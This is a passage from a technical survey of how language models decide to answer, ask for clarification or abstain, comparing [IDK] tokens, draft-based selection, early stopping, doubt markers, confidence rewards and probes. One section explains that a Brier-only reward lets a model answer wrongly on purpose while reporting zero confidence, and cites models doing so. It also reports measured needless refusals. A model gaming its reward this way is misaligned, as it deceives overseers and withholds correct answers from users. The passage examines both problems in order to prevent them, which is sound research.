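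Reasoning models provide more evidence of mismatches. Many have a "think" mode, in which they reason at length before answering, and a "no-think" mode, in which they should answer directly. Both modes use the same network, and control tokens in the prompt select the mode. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens in no-think mode on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 11,394 in think mode.

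Further training can make a model's no-think mode more like its think mode. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) studied three models after additional training in no-think mode only. The models became more accurate, but their internal states also moved toward those of think mode, and their text contained more signs of deliberation. In the nine cases where training had both raised accuracy and moved the model toward think mode, reversing the shift in internal states without changing the trained weights removed 42% to 79% of the improvement. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reached a similar conclusion.

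A refuse token could lose its meaning in the same way if later training rewarded correct answers regardless of the token in front of them, although neither study tested this. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) addresses the problem in reasoning models by giving each mode its own version of some of the network's layers, which made no-think answers shorter and more accurate. Doing the same for response types would move the design partway back toward separate components.

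### A token that can appear anywhere

In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) added a token, [IDK], that can replace any word the model is about to get wrong. A model completing "Paris is the capital of" should produce [IDK] if it would otherwise write "Germany". The token can therefore appear after the model has started answering, so this isn't strictly a two-stage design.

Cohen and colleagues trained existing models further on ordinary text, where the next word is always available as the correct answer. Standard training asks the model to put all its probability on that word. Their method moves a share u of the target to [IDK] whenever the model's most probable token is wrong:

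u = Π × (1 − P(correct token) / P(most probable token))

loss = −(1 − u) × log P(correct token) − u × log P([IDK])

They call u the uncertainty factor (and write it as λ, which here already stands for the penalty for a wrong answer). Π is a cap, which they set to 0.5. When the most probable token is correct, u is zero and a penalty for needless use takes over:

loss = −log P(correct token) − log(1 − P([IDK]))

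In the birthday example, the model gives March a probability of 0.12 and each other month about 0.08. If the person was born in July, u is 0.5 × (1 − 0.08/0.12), or about 0.17, so the training target is 0.83 for July and 0.17 for [IDK]. If the model instead gives March 0.9 and July 0.01, u is about 0.49, and the target is split almost evenly between July and [IDK]. The uncertainty factor is largest when the model is confidently wrong, despite its name. If the person was born in March, the model's top choice is right, and the penalty applies. The penalty is 0.01 if the model gives [IDK] a probability of 0.01, and 2.3 if the model gives [IDK] 0.9.

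Because of the cap, [IDK] never gets a larger share of the target than the correct word. It can still become the model's top choice because the correct word varies, while [IDK] is always the same token. Suppose 12% of the people in the training text were born in March and 8% in each other month, and the model can't tell the people apart. The initial targets then average 0.12 for March, about 0.07 for each other month and about 0.15 for [IDK]. The penalty for using [IDK] needlessly lowers the last figure somewhat.

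The main results are for Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023. PopQA is a set of factual questions, which Cohen and colleagues rewrote as sentences for the model to complete. Precision is the share of attempted completions that were correct, and recall is the share of all questions that the model completed correctly. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Method on PopQA | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
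|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.5% | 35.5% | 64.5 |
| Threshold on the first answer token's probability | 64.6% | 20.6% | 11.3 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 68.7% | 20.4% | 9.3 |
| [IDK] training | 78.1% | 20.5% | 5.7 |

Per 100 questions, [IDK] training removed about 59 wrong answers and 15 right ones. The original model would still score higher under ordinary grading, 35.5 to 20.5, but the trained model does better if each wrong answer loses more than about a quarter of a point. A threshold on the original model's probabilities achieves much of the improvement without training. It removed 53 wrong answers per 100 questions at almost the same recall, though it left about twice as many errors as [IDK] training did.

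The losses were smaller on TriviaQA, where precision rose from 52.0% to 72.5% and recall stayed at 52.0%. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of the trained model's remaining failures across five datasets. In 68.5% of them, the model gave the same wrong answer as before training. In another 9%, the original model had answered correctly.

The token is harder to use in long replies because it could appear at many points. When Cohen and colleagues tested summarization, they set the software to ignore [IDK]. The test therefore shows that the training hardly damaged the model's writing, but not how the token would help with a long answer. A later study, *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025), found that [IDK] training made it easier to predict from a model's internal states whether an answer would be correct, and that the best predictions came from earlier layers of the network.

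### Where the training labels come from

Any such token depends on training labels that specify when the model should use it. CoCoNot's labels describe the question, so they're the same for every model. Such labels work for a question with a false premise, but not for a question about the flour price, which one model may know and another may not.

A common alternative is to ask the model each training question, check its answers against a reference, and replace the wrong ones with "I don't know". Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, found that this simple recipe causes many needless refusals. On TriviaQA, it cut the share of questions that a model answered correctly from 45.05% to 28.57%. They identify two causes:

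- Two questions can look almost identical to the model but get opposite labels, because it happened to guess one of them correctly. The model then learns to decline both.
- The labels go out of date during training. After Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct only on questions that it already answered well, it also improved on 69% of the questions where its chance of being right had been below one half. The old labels would still teach it to decline them.

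To solve this, they leave out questions the model is likely to improve on, and choose the remaining examples by how certain the model is and whether it is right.

Some of a model's apparent overcaution in using the token can come from mistakes in grading its answers. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) samples five answers to each question and adds an "I don't know" token only if all five are wrong. On one dataset, exact text matching agreed with a human checker on only 63.2% of answers, because it rejected correct answers that were worded differently, while a language model acting as judge agreed on 93.4%. Switching to the judge reduced the share of correct answers that the trained model marked as doubtful from 25.4% to 11.4%.

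The model's own probabilities can also supply labels without reference answers. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, had six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answer a set of factual questions. They scored each answer by the average log probability that the model had assigned to its tokens. They trained the model to say "I'm not sure" to the questions with the lowest scores and to repeat its own answers to the rest. This teaches a phrase instead of a special token, but the same labels could train either.

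They compared this method with one that uses labels based on known errors, testing both on 700 new questions at about the same coverage. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the share of answers that were wrong fell from 44.5% to 16.4% with this method and 14.9% with the error-based labels. The difference between the two methods was not statistically detectable on any of the six models. Coverage was low, though, with the Llama model answering 38% of the questions and one Qwen model only 8%.

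The free labels mark a confident wrong answer as "answer", so training has the model repeat its mistake. Asaria and colleagues report that such errors occurred on 36% of all questions. That figure must come from a setting with much higher coverage, because in the comparison no model gave wrong answers to more than about 7% of the questions. Labels based on known errors mark confident mistakes as ones to avoid, but they didn't produce detectably better results. Perhaps a model can learn to decline a particular question that it got confidently wrong, but can't recognize the same kind of mistake in a new one.

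Tokens with more than two options need more complicated labels. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) defines them by what the model can reliably answer. The model should answer if it can reliably give exactly one distinct answer, ask if at least two plausible readings lead to different answers that it can reliably give, and abstain if it can't reliably answer under any reading. A model that knows neither singer on "Gimme Shelter" should therefore abstain, even though the question is ambiguous, because it still couldn't answer if the user said which version they meant.

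### Before or after the answer

A token at the start of a reply commits the model to a choice before it has written an answer. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* tested whether the token's position matters by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to put the "I don't know" token either before or after its answer. In both versions the model still wrote an answer, so the researchers could check whether the doubt was justified.

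| Questions | Token position | Correct answers marked as doubtful | Wrong answers marked as doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (HaluEval) | before | 26.8% | 77% |
| General (HaluEval) | after | 11.4% | 56% |
| Medical (MedQA) | before | 45.2% | 76% |
| Medical (MedQA) | after | 21.6% | 51% |
| Science (SciQ) | before | 15.6% | 50% |
| Science (SciQ) | after | 3.7% | 22% |

The paper favors putting the token after the answer, since this produced fewer needless doubts and a higher score on its combined measure. It argues that waiting gives the model more information. But putting the token before the answer caught many more errors, as the last column shows (the figures for that position are derived from other rates in the paper). This could simply be because the model used the early token more often.

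The standard measure d′ shows how well a signal distinguishes two groups, regardless of how freely the signal is used. It estimates the distance between the groups in standard deviations, assuming the underlying scores follow bell curves with equal spread. On these figures, d′ is about 1.4 for general questions, 0.8 for medical ones and 1.0 for science ones, with almost no difference between the two positions. A higher threshold for the early token would probably have removed most of its apparent disadvantage. For short factual answers from this small model, writing the answer first seems to have added little information about whether it was right.

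## The view that the model should draft or reason before it chooses

Choosing a response type first only works well if the prompt already contains most of what the selector needs. That may be nearly true of short factual questions, where the small Llama model judged its answers about equally well before and after writing them. But success on a hard mathematics problem depends on steps the model hasn't taken yet. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, argue that the prompt alone often gives little information about which line of reasoning a model will follow or where it will go wrong, especially with random sampling.

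Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time. Half of its attempts begin with a sound method and succeed 95% of the time, and the other half begin with a poor one and succeed 25% of the time. With a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, the answer threshold is 80%, so a selector that chooses from the problem alone should abstain, which scores 0. A selector that chooses after the method is clear can answer in the good half, where the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75, and abstain in the other half. Its average score is 0.375.

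In the notation used earlier, the system first writes a draft d, and the selector then works from the prompt and the draft together:

P(c, a | x) = Σ_d P(d | x) × P(c | x, d) × P(a | x, c, d)

The selector has more to go on, but the system now has to write something before it chooses.

### Ten drafts and a second prompt

Baan and colleagues built a method called Belief-Augmented Generation on this idea. It needs no training and works with closed models, at the price of ten extra samples per reply:

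1. The software gives the model the user's question ten separate times and keeps all ten answers as drafts.
2. It puts the question and the drafts into a new prompt, which explains when to answer, ask for clarification or abstain.
3. In a single reply, the model names its choice, gives a short reason and writes a message. The user sees only the message.
4. If the message was a clarifying question, the software can collect ten new drafts after the user replies. The model then either answers or abstains.

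In one run, a user asked Qwen3-14B who plays the queen on *Game of Thrones*. The answer in one draft was Emilia Clarke, who plays Daenerys Targaryen, and in another it was Lena Headey, who plays Cersei Lannister. The model asked which queen the user meant and gave those two as examples. The user meant a third queen, Margaery Tyrell. The answer in nine of the ten new drafts was Natalie Dormer, which the model correctly gave as its final answer.

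For the question about the price of flour, by contrast, the drafts would probably contain several different prices for the same flour, market and date. Under the instructions, the model should abstain when its drafts contradict each other and asking the user a question would not resolve the contradiction.

Baan and colleagues tried three versions of the instructions. In the simplest, the model mainly checks whether the drafts are consistent. Another adds that a direct answer should represent the drafts as a whole. In the most elaborate, the model groups the drafts by meaning and then suggests how the question could be read to produce each group. In the second round, the model should answer only if more than 70% of the new drafts support the same claim.

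The method still picks a response type before writing the text that the user reads, but it does so after an answer already exists. The stages are also less separate, because one call both makes the choice and writes the message.

### How much the drafts helped

The test used the 1,832 search questions described earlier and six models with their reasoning modes switched off. Gemini-2.5-Flash simulated the user. It was given the intended reading of each search question and answered the models' clarifying questions, or replied "I don't know" if those questions were no help. It revealed the correct answer in only 0.7% of its replies.

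In ordinary use, the models asked for clarification or abstained on just 3% of the questions. The table shows accuracy on the questions they answered. The last two columns show results when a second round was allowed, and the last one uses whichever version of the instructions worked best for each model.

| Model | Ordinary answers | Options explained, no drafts | Options explained, ten drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
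| OLMo2-7B | 33.9% | 41.5% | 44.7% |
| OLMo2-13B | 45.3% | 46.8% | 55.6% |
| OLMo3-7B | 24.7% | 29.5% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1% | 34.6% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.1% | 42.8% | 63.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59.1% | 67.4% | 69.8% |

The average gain over ordinary answers is 18.5 points. For Gemini, the strongest of the six models, most of the gain came from explaining the options, and the drafts added only 2.4 points. Picking the best instructions afterwards also makes the method look better than it is, since Qwen3-8B scored from 40.8% to 60.2% depending on the version of the instructions.

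Part of the accuracy gain comes from abstaining. Questions on which a model abstains don't count toward its accuracy, so accuracy can rise without any answer improving. For example, a model might get 40 of 100 questions right. If it abstains on 40 questions and would have got only 5 of those right, it gets 35 of the remaining 60 right, or 58%. Abstaining was the main source of the gain for both Qwen models, while for Gemini the three response types contributed more evenly. The method is meant to remove wrong answers, but a fair comparison with other methods would require them all to answer the same share of questions.

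The remaining answers also contain many errors. At 69.8% accuracy, answering scores higher than always abstaining only if a wrong answer loses less than about 2.3 points. With λ = 4, all six models would have scored higher by always abstaining.

The drafts did help the models pick which questions to decline. With drafts, Qwen3-14B's ordinary answers were right 68.5% of the time on questions it chose to answer in the first round, and 12.2% of the time on those it chose to decline. Without drafts, the figures were 45.2% and 19.6%. These accuracies imply that the model chose to answer roughly half of the questions in the first round when it had drafts, and about four-fifths when it didn't.

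### Asking or abstaining

The drafts were much less useful for deciding between asking and abstaining. Of the questions where Qwen3-14B asked for clarification, 61.3% were ambiguous, barely above the 58.5% in the whole set. Without drafts the share was 69.0%, though the model asked or abstained much less often. Disagreement among drafts, like a spread of probabilities, doesn't by itself show whether the question is ambiguous or the model lacks the knowledge to answer it.

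Baan and colleagues found that models sometimes invented ambiguities to explain their own errors. For example, when the drafts named different actors for one film role, a model might treat the film as having several adaptations and ask which one the user meant. The instruction to find a reading for each group of drafts encourages this, because a model can nearly always produce one. With the flour question, it might needlessly ask about the size of the sack.

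Other tests have found the same bias. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 650 cases in which a document was missing, the question was ambiguous, or the problem was too hard for the model. The right responses were, respectively, to search, ask the user, or reason step by step. The best model chose correctly 55% of the time. Llama-3-70B scored 41%, barely better than the 38% it would have scored by always asking the user. It recognized 97% of the ambiguous questions but only 2% of the problems that were too hard. In one example, a user clearly asks for a yoga class in New York, but the model is also given a document about classes in London and asks whether the user means London.

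Extra reasoning doesn't reliably fix this. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, told 18 models to answer each question, label it as unclear or unanswerable, or state that it was beyond their ability. On mathematics, the instruct version of Qwen3-235B had an F1 score of 84.8 out of 100 for recognizing its own limits. The thinking version scored 0.0, although both solved about 80% of the solvable problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning makes a model more likely to treat every problem as solvable and to attribute its failures to a faulty question.

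But those two versions were trained separately, so reasoning may not be the cause. Qwen3-32B gives a cleaner comparison because the same network can run with reasoning on or off. Turning it on lowered the score from 52.2 to 35.0 on mathematics but raised it from 55.2 to 65.0 on factual questions. On this evidence, reasoning may help a model detect that it lacks a fact, even if it makes the model worse at reporting that it can't solve a problem.

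*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could recognize ambiguity when told to analyze a question, but rarely asked for clarification when told to answer it. A separate step for judging the question might therefore help even if the model doesn't draft an answer first.

A more direct test is whether clarification narrows the answers, as in the entropy calculation described earlier. In the experiment by Baan and colleagues, the user's reply reduced the spread of Gemini's answers by 54% but the spread of OLMo3-7B's by only 1.7%, probably because OLMo3-7B lacked the facts. *CLAIM* (2026) uses disagreement among sampled answers to decide whether a question is worth clarifying, and builds training examples from the change in uncertainty after clarification.

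Liu and colleagues instead have the model draft a follow-up question before choosing. If the follow-up has one factual answer, the system searches for it. If several answers would fit, as with "Which match?", the system asks the user. If the follow-up repeats the original question, the model reasons further. This last rule could fail on the flour question, where the user asked for the missing fact itself and reasoning can't supply it.

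### When the drafts agree on a mistake

The main weakness of relying on drafts is that all ten can agree and be wrong, as Baan and colleagues acknowledge. About half of Gemini's sets of ten drafts contained only one distinct answer. On the questions Gemini chose to answer directly, about a third of its ordinary answers were marked wrong. Some of these answered a different reading of the question from the one the user had in mind, and others were marked against out-of-date reference answers, but the rest would have reached the user with no sign of doubt.

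*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model repeats, with the same meaning, in all 15 further samples. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports that a standard measure of disagreement in that study scored 0.88 at detecting inconsistent errors but only 0.46 at detecting self-consistent ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

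Althoubi then tested whether reasoning makes errors more alike. The experiment ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, taking eight samples per problem on five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random would match:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is how many of them are a particular answer a. If three of five wrong answers are "12" and the other two are "15", C is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4.

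Reasoning raised the average C in all ten comparisons, typically by about 0.13. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on one set of mathematics problems. The models also made far fewer mistakes with reasoning on, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. A selector that relies on agreement would therefore have fewer errors to catch, but the remaining ones would be harder to spot. The experiment didn't cover obscure facts such as birthdays, where wrong answers may vary more.

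### Asking the same question twice

A check that needs less computation compares just two answers. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) ask a model each multiple-choice question twice, once with four options and once with "I don't know" added as a fifth. If the model picks the same option both times, the system gives that answer; otherwise, it abstains.

They tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions, without step-by-step reasoning. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 40 to 20, but the system also withheld about 9 right answers. Their main measure, composite risk, which counts both wrong answers and withheld right answers, fell by 10.81 points. Under the scoring used earlier, withholding answers this way is worthwhile if a wrong answer loses more than about half a point.

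The models rarely chose "I don't know". On one set, Qwen changed only 2 of its wrong answers to that option and 21 to a different substantive option. The extra option seems to work mainly by getting the model to change answers it held weakly. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal didn't compare this with asking twice using the same four options, reordered the second time, so it isn't clear that "I don't know" is needed.

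The benefit shrinks as models improve. Composite risk fell by more than 25 points for Llama on questions where its initial accuracy was about 32%, but it did not fall for Qwen on questions where its initial accuracy was about 85%. A confident mistake also goes undetected if the model repeats it after the second prompt, just as it does when ten drafts agree on it.

Second Guess drops most of the two-stage idea. The system generates an answer first, then chooses only whether to show it. It can't ask for clarification, and an unstable answer doesn't indicate which kind of gap caused it.

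### Stopping partway through

Davidov and colleagues let the model start reasoning and stop it when success looks unlikely. A small network reads the model's hidden states at every token and estimates the probability that the final answer will be right. To train this network, they had the model work through many problems to the end and labeled every point in each attempt by whether that attempt's final answer was correct.

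They score a right answer 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention r, and stop an attempt when its estimated probability of being right falls below r. As with Chow's rule, this is the earlier scoring on a different scale, with r as the answer threshold. They prove that, with perfect estimates, this rule does at least as well as applying the same threshold to the prompt alone. The first check uses only the prompt, and later checks can catch attempts that go wrong after a good start. A single later check can sometimes do better than this rule, because an attempt that looks hopeless early on may recover by then.

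The estimates are imperfect in practice, but the results on competition mathematics were strong. The table shows each system's accuracy on the 10% of problems it answered when it abstained on the rest. The middle columns use the best of three methods for estimating success at a single point.

| Model | Answering everything | Deciding from the prompt | Deciding after 100 tokens | Checking every token |
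|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

This comparison is fairer than the one for Belief-Augmented Generation because every method that abstains answers the same share of problems, but that share is very low. Phi-3-mini would answer 10 out of 100 problems and get about 6 right, whereas it would get 16 right by attempting them all. On easier school mathematics, abstaining on 10% of the problems raised accuracy from about 88% to 92%.

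These results support delaying the choice when a problem takes many steps. The system begins every problem as though it will answer and reconsiders at each token, rather than choosing once at the start. The method needs training problems with checkable answers and access to the model's hidden states. Its only alternative to answering is to stop, although the system can then hand the problem to a person or a stronger model.

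### Marking doubt along the way

A model can also flag doubtful steps as it reasons. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to write an "uncertain" marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. During training, a right answer earned 5 points without a marker and 3.5 with one, while a wrong answer earned −2 without a marker and 0 with one. A further penalty discouraged using the marker more than twice.

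If q is the probability that the answer will be right, the expected reward is 3.5q with the marker and 5q − 2(1 − q) = 7q − 2 without it. Using the marker has the higher expected reward when q is below 4/7, or about 0.57, so these rewards train the model to flag answers whose probability of being right is below that. This cutoff is well below the answer threshold of 0.8 for λ = 4.

When asked where the founder of the National Women's Party was born, the trained model correctly named Alice Paul, then wrote the marker because it couldn't supply her birthplace. The marker shows which fact is missing, so the system could look up only that fact. A selector at the start would have had to judge the whole question at once.

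Guo and colleagues report that confident errors with no marker fell from 48.5% to 4.3% of all wrong answers, but that figure depends on a rough rule for deciding which errors count as confident. By a simpler count, based on their results across six sets of factual questions, unmarked wrong answers fell from about 44 to 13 per 100 questions. However, about 41% of the trained model's unmarked answers were still wrong. The model also put the marker on about 36% of its right answers, including the correct statement that England last won the World Cup in 1966.

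The marker works least well when the model doesn't reason. When asked which sport has positions called driver, bucket, hole and point, the trained model immediately answered golf, but the right answer is water polo. Permission to express doubt partway through doesn't prevent this kind of confident error, because there is no intermediate step at which doubt could appear.

Some methods look for doubt in a model's ordinary reasoning without training the model to mark it. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) scores uncertainty from words that express hesitation or checking, using a separate word list for each model. However, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that "wait" and "but" were among the most common signs of deliberation both before and after a model settled on its answer. These words may still help predict errors, but they don't reliably show that the model is reconsidering.

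A model that uses a doubt marker leaves the choice of response type to the surrounding software. The marker shows where there may be a problem, and the software decides whether to search, ask or abstain. Guo and colleagues tested the marker as a trigger for searching and compared it with a confidence score that they trained the model to give after its answer. The marker triggered searches on 61.4% of questions, and final accuracy was 40.9%. The confidence score triggered searches on only 48.1%, and accuracy was slightly higher, at 41.6%.

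## The view that the model should always answer and be filtered by its confidence

A confidence score like the one Guo and colleagues tested can replace the trained selector. The model answers every question in training and never learns to abstain. When the model is deployed, each answer comes with a confidence report, a numerical estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, and ordinary code shows the user only answers with estimates above a threshold.

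A developer who wants fewer errors can raise the confidence threshold. A hospital could run a model with a threshold of 0.95, and a quiz app could run the same model at 0.5. The system also produces an answer to every question it declines, so a researcher can check how many of the withheld answers were right. But the method depends on the quality of the confidence score, which the developer can train the model to write or have a separate component compute.

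### Rewarding honest confidence

A scoring rule grades a confidence report against what actually happened. It is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. Let q be the reported confidence, and let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is (q − z)². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

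p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The reported confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when q = p. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, reporting 0.3 gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while reporting 0.9 gives 0.57.

Subtracting the penalty from 1 turns it into a reward, and the honest report then scores 0.79. Used alone, this reward would encourage the model to answer wrongly on purpose, because the model controls its answers as well as the confidence it reports. It could give the price of flour as minus four euros, report zero confidence and collect the full score of 1. An honest attempt scores less than 1 on every question where the model is unsure.

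The remedy is to add a reward w for being right. Leaving out the constant 1, an honest attempt is now worth

wp − p(1 − p) = p(w − 1 + p)

and deliberate failure is worth 0. With w = 0.5, an attempt with a 30% chance is worth −0.06, so failing still pays. With w = 1 it is worth 0.09, and no attempt with any chance of success is worth less than failing. A weight above 1 removes the incentive by a wider margin. For a flour price with a 2% chance of being right, trying is worth only 0.0004 at w = 1 but 0.0204 at w = 2.

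Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proved that with w = 1 a model gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of success. They also point out that no fixed w works for some proper rules. One is log loss, whose penalty has no upper limit. For the flour price with a 2% chance of being right, the expected log loss is 0.098 even with an honest report, so w would have to be at least 4.9, and it would have to keep growing for less likely answers.

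The danger also arises in practice. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that models failed selectively on ordinary datasets when the reward allowed it, while rewards that met the paper's safety conditions were resistant to this.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the stated penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Suppose a model faces one question under every answer threshold t at once, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer at each threshold. The model reports confidence q and answers wherever t is below q. Weighting each threshold by 2(1 − t) and adding up the results gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Training a model on its confidence therefore prepares it for every penalty, whereas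 a reward for abstaining prepares it for only one.

### What the training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed to answer. It reasoned, answered, wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty and then reported its confidence as a number.

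The table gives two measures of how well the model's reported confidence tracks whether its answers are right. Calibration error is the average gap between reported confidence and accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The last two columns are averages over six datasets that the model didn't train on.

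| Source of the confidence report | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, other data | AUROC, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model rewarded only for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same model, probability of its answer tokens | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Same model, separate trained classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Model rewarded for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

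The fall in calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 is impressive, and accuracy dropped by less than a point. But a filter depends more on AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 62% of the time and always reports 0.62 has no calibration error, but any threshold would show either all of its answers or none. On the kind of question used in training, the trained confidence report separated right from wrong slightly less well than the token probabilities, which the model already produces. Those probabilities were badly calibrated, but a developer can correct for that by picking the threshold from past results. The trained report's advantage was on unfamiliar data. Even there, it was off by about 21 points on average, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

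Guo and colleagues used the same reward, written differently. Training with it sharply reduced calibration error and overconfident wrong answers, although the model they trained from Qwen mostly gave low confidence scores.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) later applied the method to Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, with less encouraging results. Calibration error fell, but AUROC did not improve. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, yet average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The model had mostly learned to report lower confidence overall, and it still couldn't identify which answers warranted low confidence.

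They trace this to the model's habits before training. Three models they examined reported confidence below 0.5 less than 5% of the time, even though many of their answers were wrong. In this kind of training, a model learns only from the numbers it happens to write, and the push towards each number is proportional to how often the model already writes it. If two numbers are equally good but the model writes one 50% of the time and the other 1%, the rare one gets a fiftieth of the push.

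Their remedy is to first give the model a round of ordinary training on examples spread evenly over the confidence scale. Each target confidence is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the result of that attempt (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, a right attempt gets a target of 0.65 and a wrong one 0.15. This improved calibration and AUROC with five training methods. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) instead separates training for accuracy from training for calibration, having found that the two pull the model in conflicting directions.

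### Abstaining without learning to abstain

A developer can also leave confidence out of the model's training. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first trained models only to answer correctly, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. They then fitted a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states and predicts whether its answer is right, and withheld the answers that the probe rated unlikely to be right.

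They compared this with three ways of training a model to abstain. R-Tuning fine-tunes the model to say "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge. TruthRL gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, and UCPO adjusts the reward for abstaining as training proceeds. All the methods started from the same three models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and used the same training data. They then set the probe's threshold so that the filtered system answered as many questions as the method it was being compared with. The table averages the results over the three models and three sets of factual questions.

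| Rival method | Questions answered | Wrong answers, rival | Wrong answers, probe on the original model | Wrong answers, probe after accuracy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 43% | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 56% | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 41% | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The filter clearly beats R-Tuning and UCPO, but its results are closer to even with TruthRL's. Compared with three versions of TruthRL that had different rewards for abstaining, the filtered system's error rate was 1.5 points lower on average, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. All of that lead came from Qwen3-8B, and on the other two models the filtered system's error rate was 0.3 points higher.

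TruthRL beats a filter on the original model. For a fixed number of answered questions, a method can reduce errors only by turning wrong answers into right ones or by withholding more of the wrong ones. The original model would have got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a filter based on disagreement among repeated answers, but only 59.5% for one based on plain token probabilities. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering better, so training to abstain apparently did little to identify mistakes that a good filter couldn't find afterwards.

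The filter is also much easier to adjust. On one dataset, Qwen3-8B with the probe got 14.2% of its answers wrong when it answered 78% of the questions, and 3.1% wrong when it answered 46%. If a wrong answer loses 4 points (λ = 4), this change in threshold raises the average score per question from about 0.23 to 0.39. In contrast, changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5 and retraining moved its coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. Che and colleagues attribute this narrow range to the training process.

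Accuracy training weakened some of the signals a filter could use, especially in Llama, so the probe had to be refitted afterwards. Refitting requires questions with checked answers.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A developer might want to promise that at most 10% of the displayed answers are wrong. The obvious method is to try different confidence thresholds on questions with known answers and keep the lowest one with an error rate under 10%. However, that threshold may have met the target on those questions only by chance. In *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), thresholds chosen without allowing for chance gave error rates above a 15% target in 61% to 93% of runs.

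Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, allow for luck as follows:

1. Run the model on the practice questions, and record an uncertainty score and whether each answer was right.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the answers it would let through and how many of those were wrong.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the true error rate that would hold in, say, 95% of practice sets.
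4. Choose the loosest threshold whose upper limit is within the target. If there isn't one, report that the target is out of reach.

Suppose a threshold lets through 500 practice answers and 30 of them are wrong, an observed error rate of 6%. A simple formula adds √(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 500)), or about 5.5 points, giving an upper limit of 11.5%, which fails a 10% target. An exact calculation for such counts (the Clopper–Pearson bound) gives about 8%, which passes. The score needn't be a probability, as long as wrong answers tend to be ranked as more uncertain. *COIN* used the same approach earlier, and *I-CALM* (2026) applies it to the model's own stated confidence.

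Dong and Shinnou tested seven models, each on 100 random splits of the data into practice and test questions. Qwen2.5-3B got 16.3% of trivia questions wrong when it answered them all. With a 10% error target and the exact bound, it answered 52% of the questions and got 8.6% of those wrong. With a 5% target, it answered 24% of the questions, and in 34 of the 100 splits no confidence threshold qualified.

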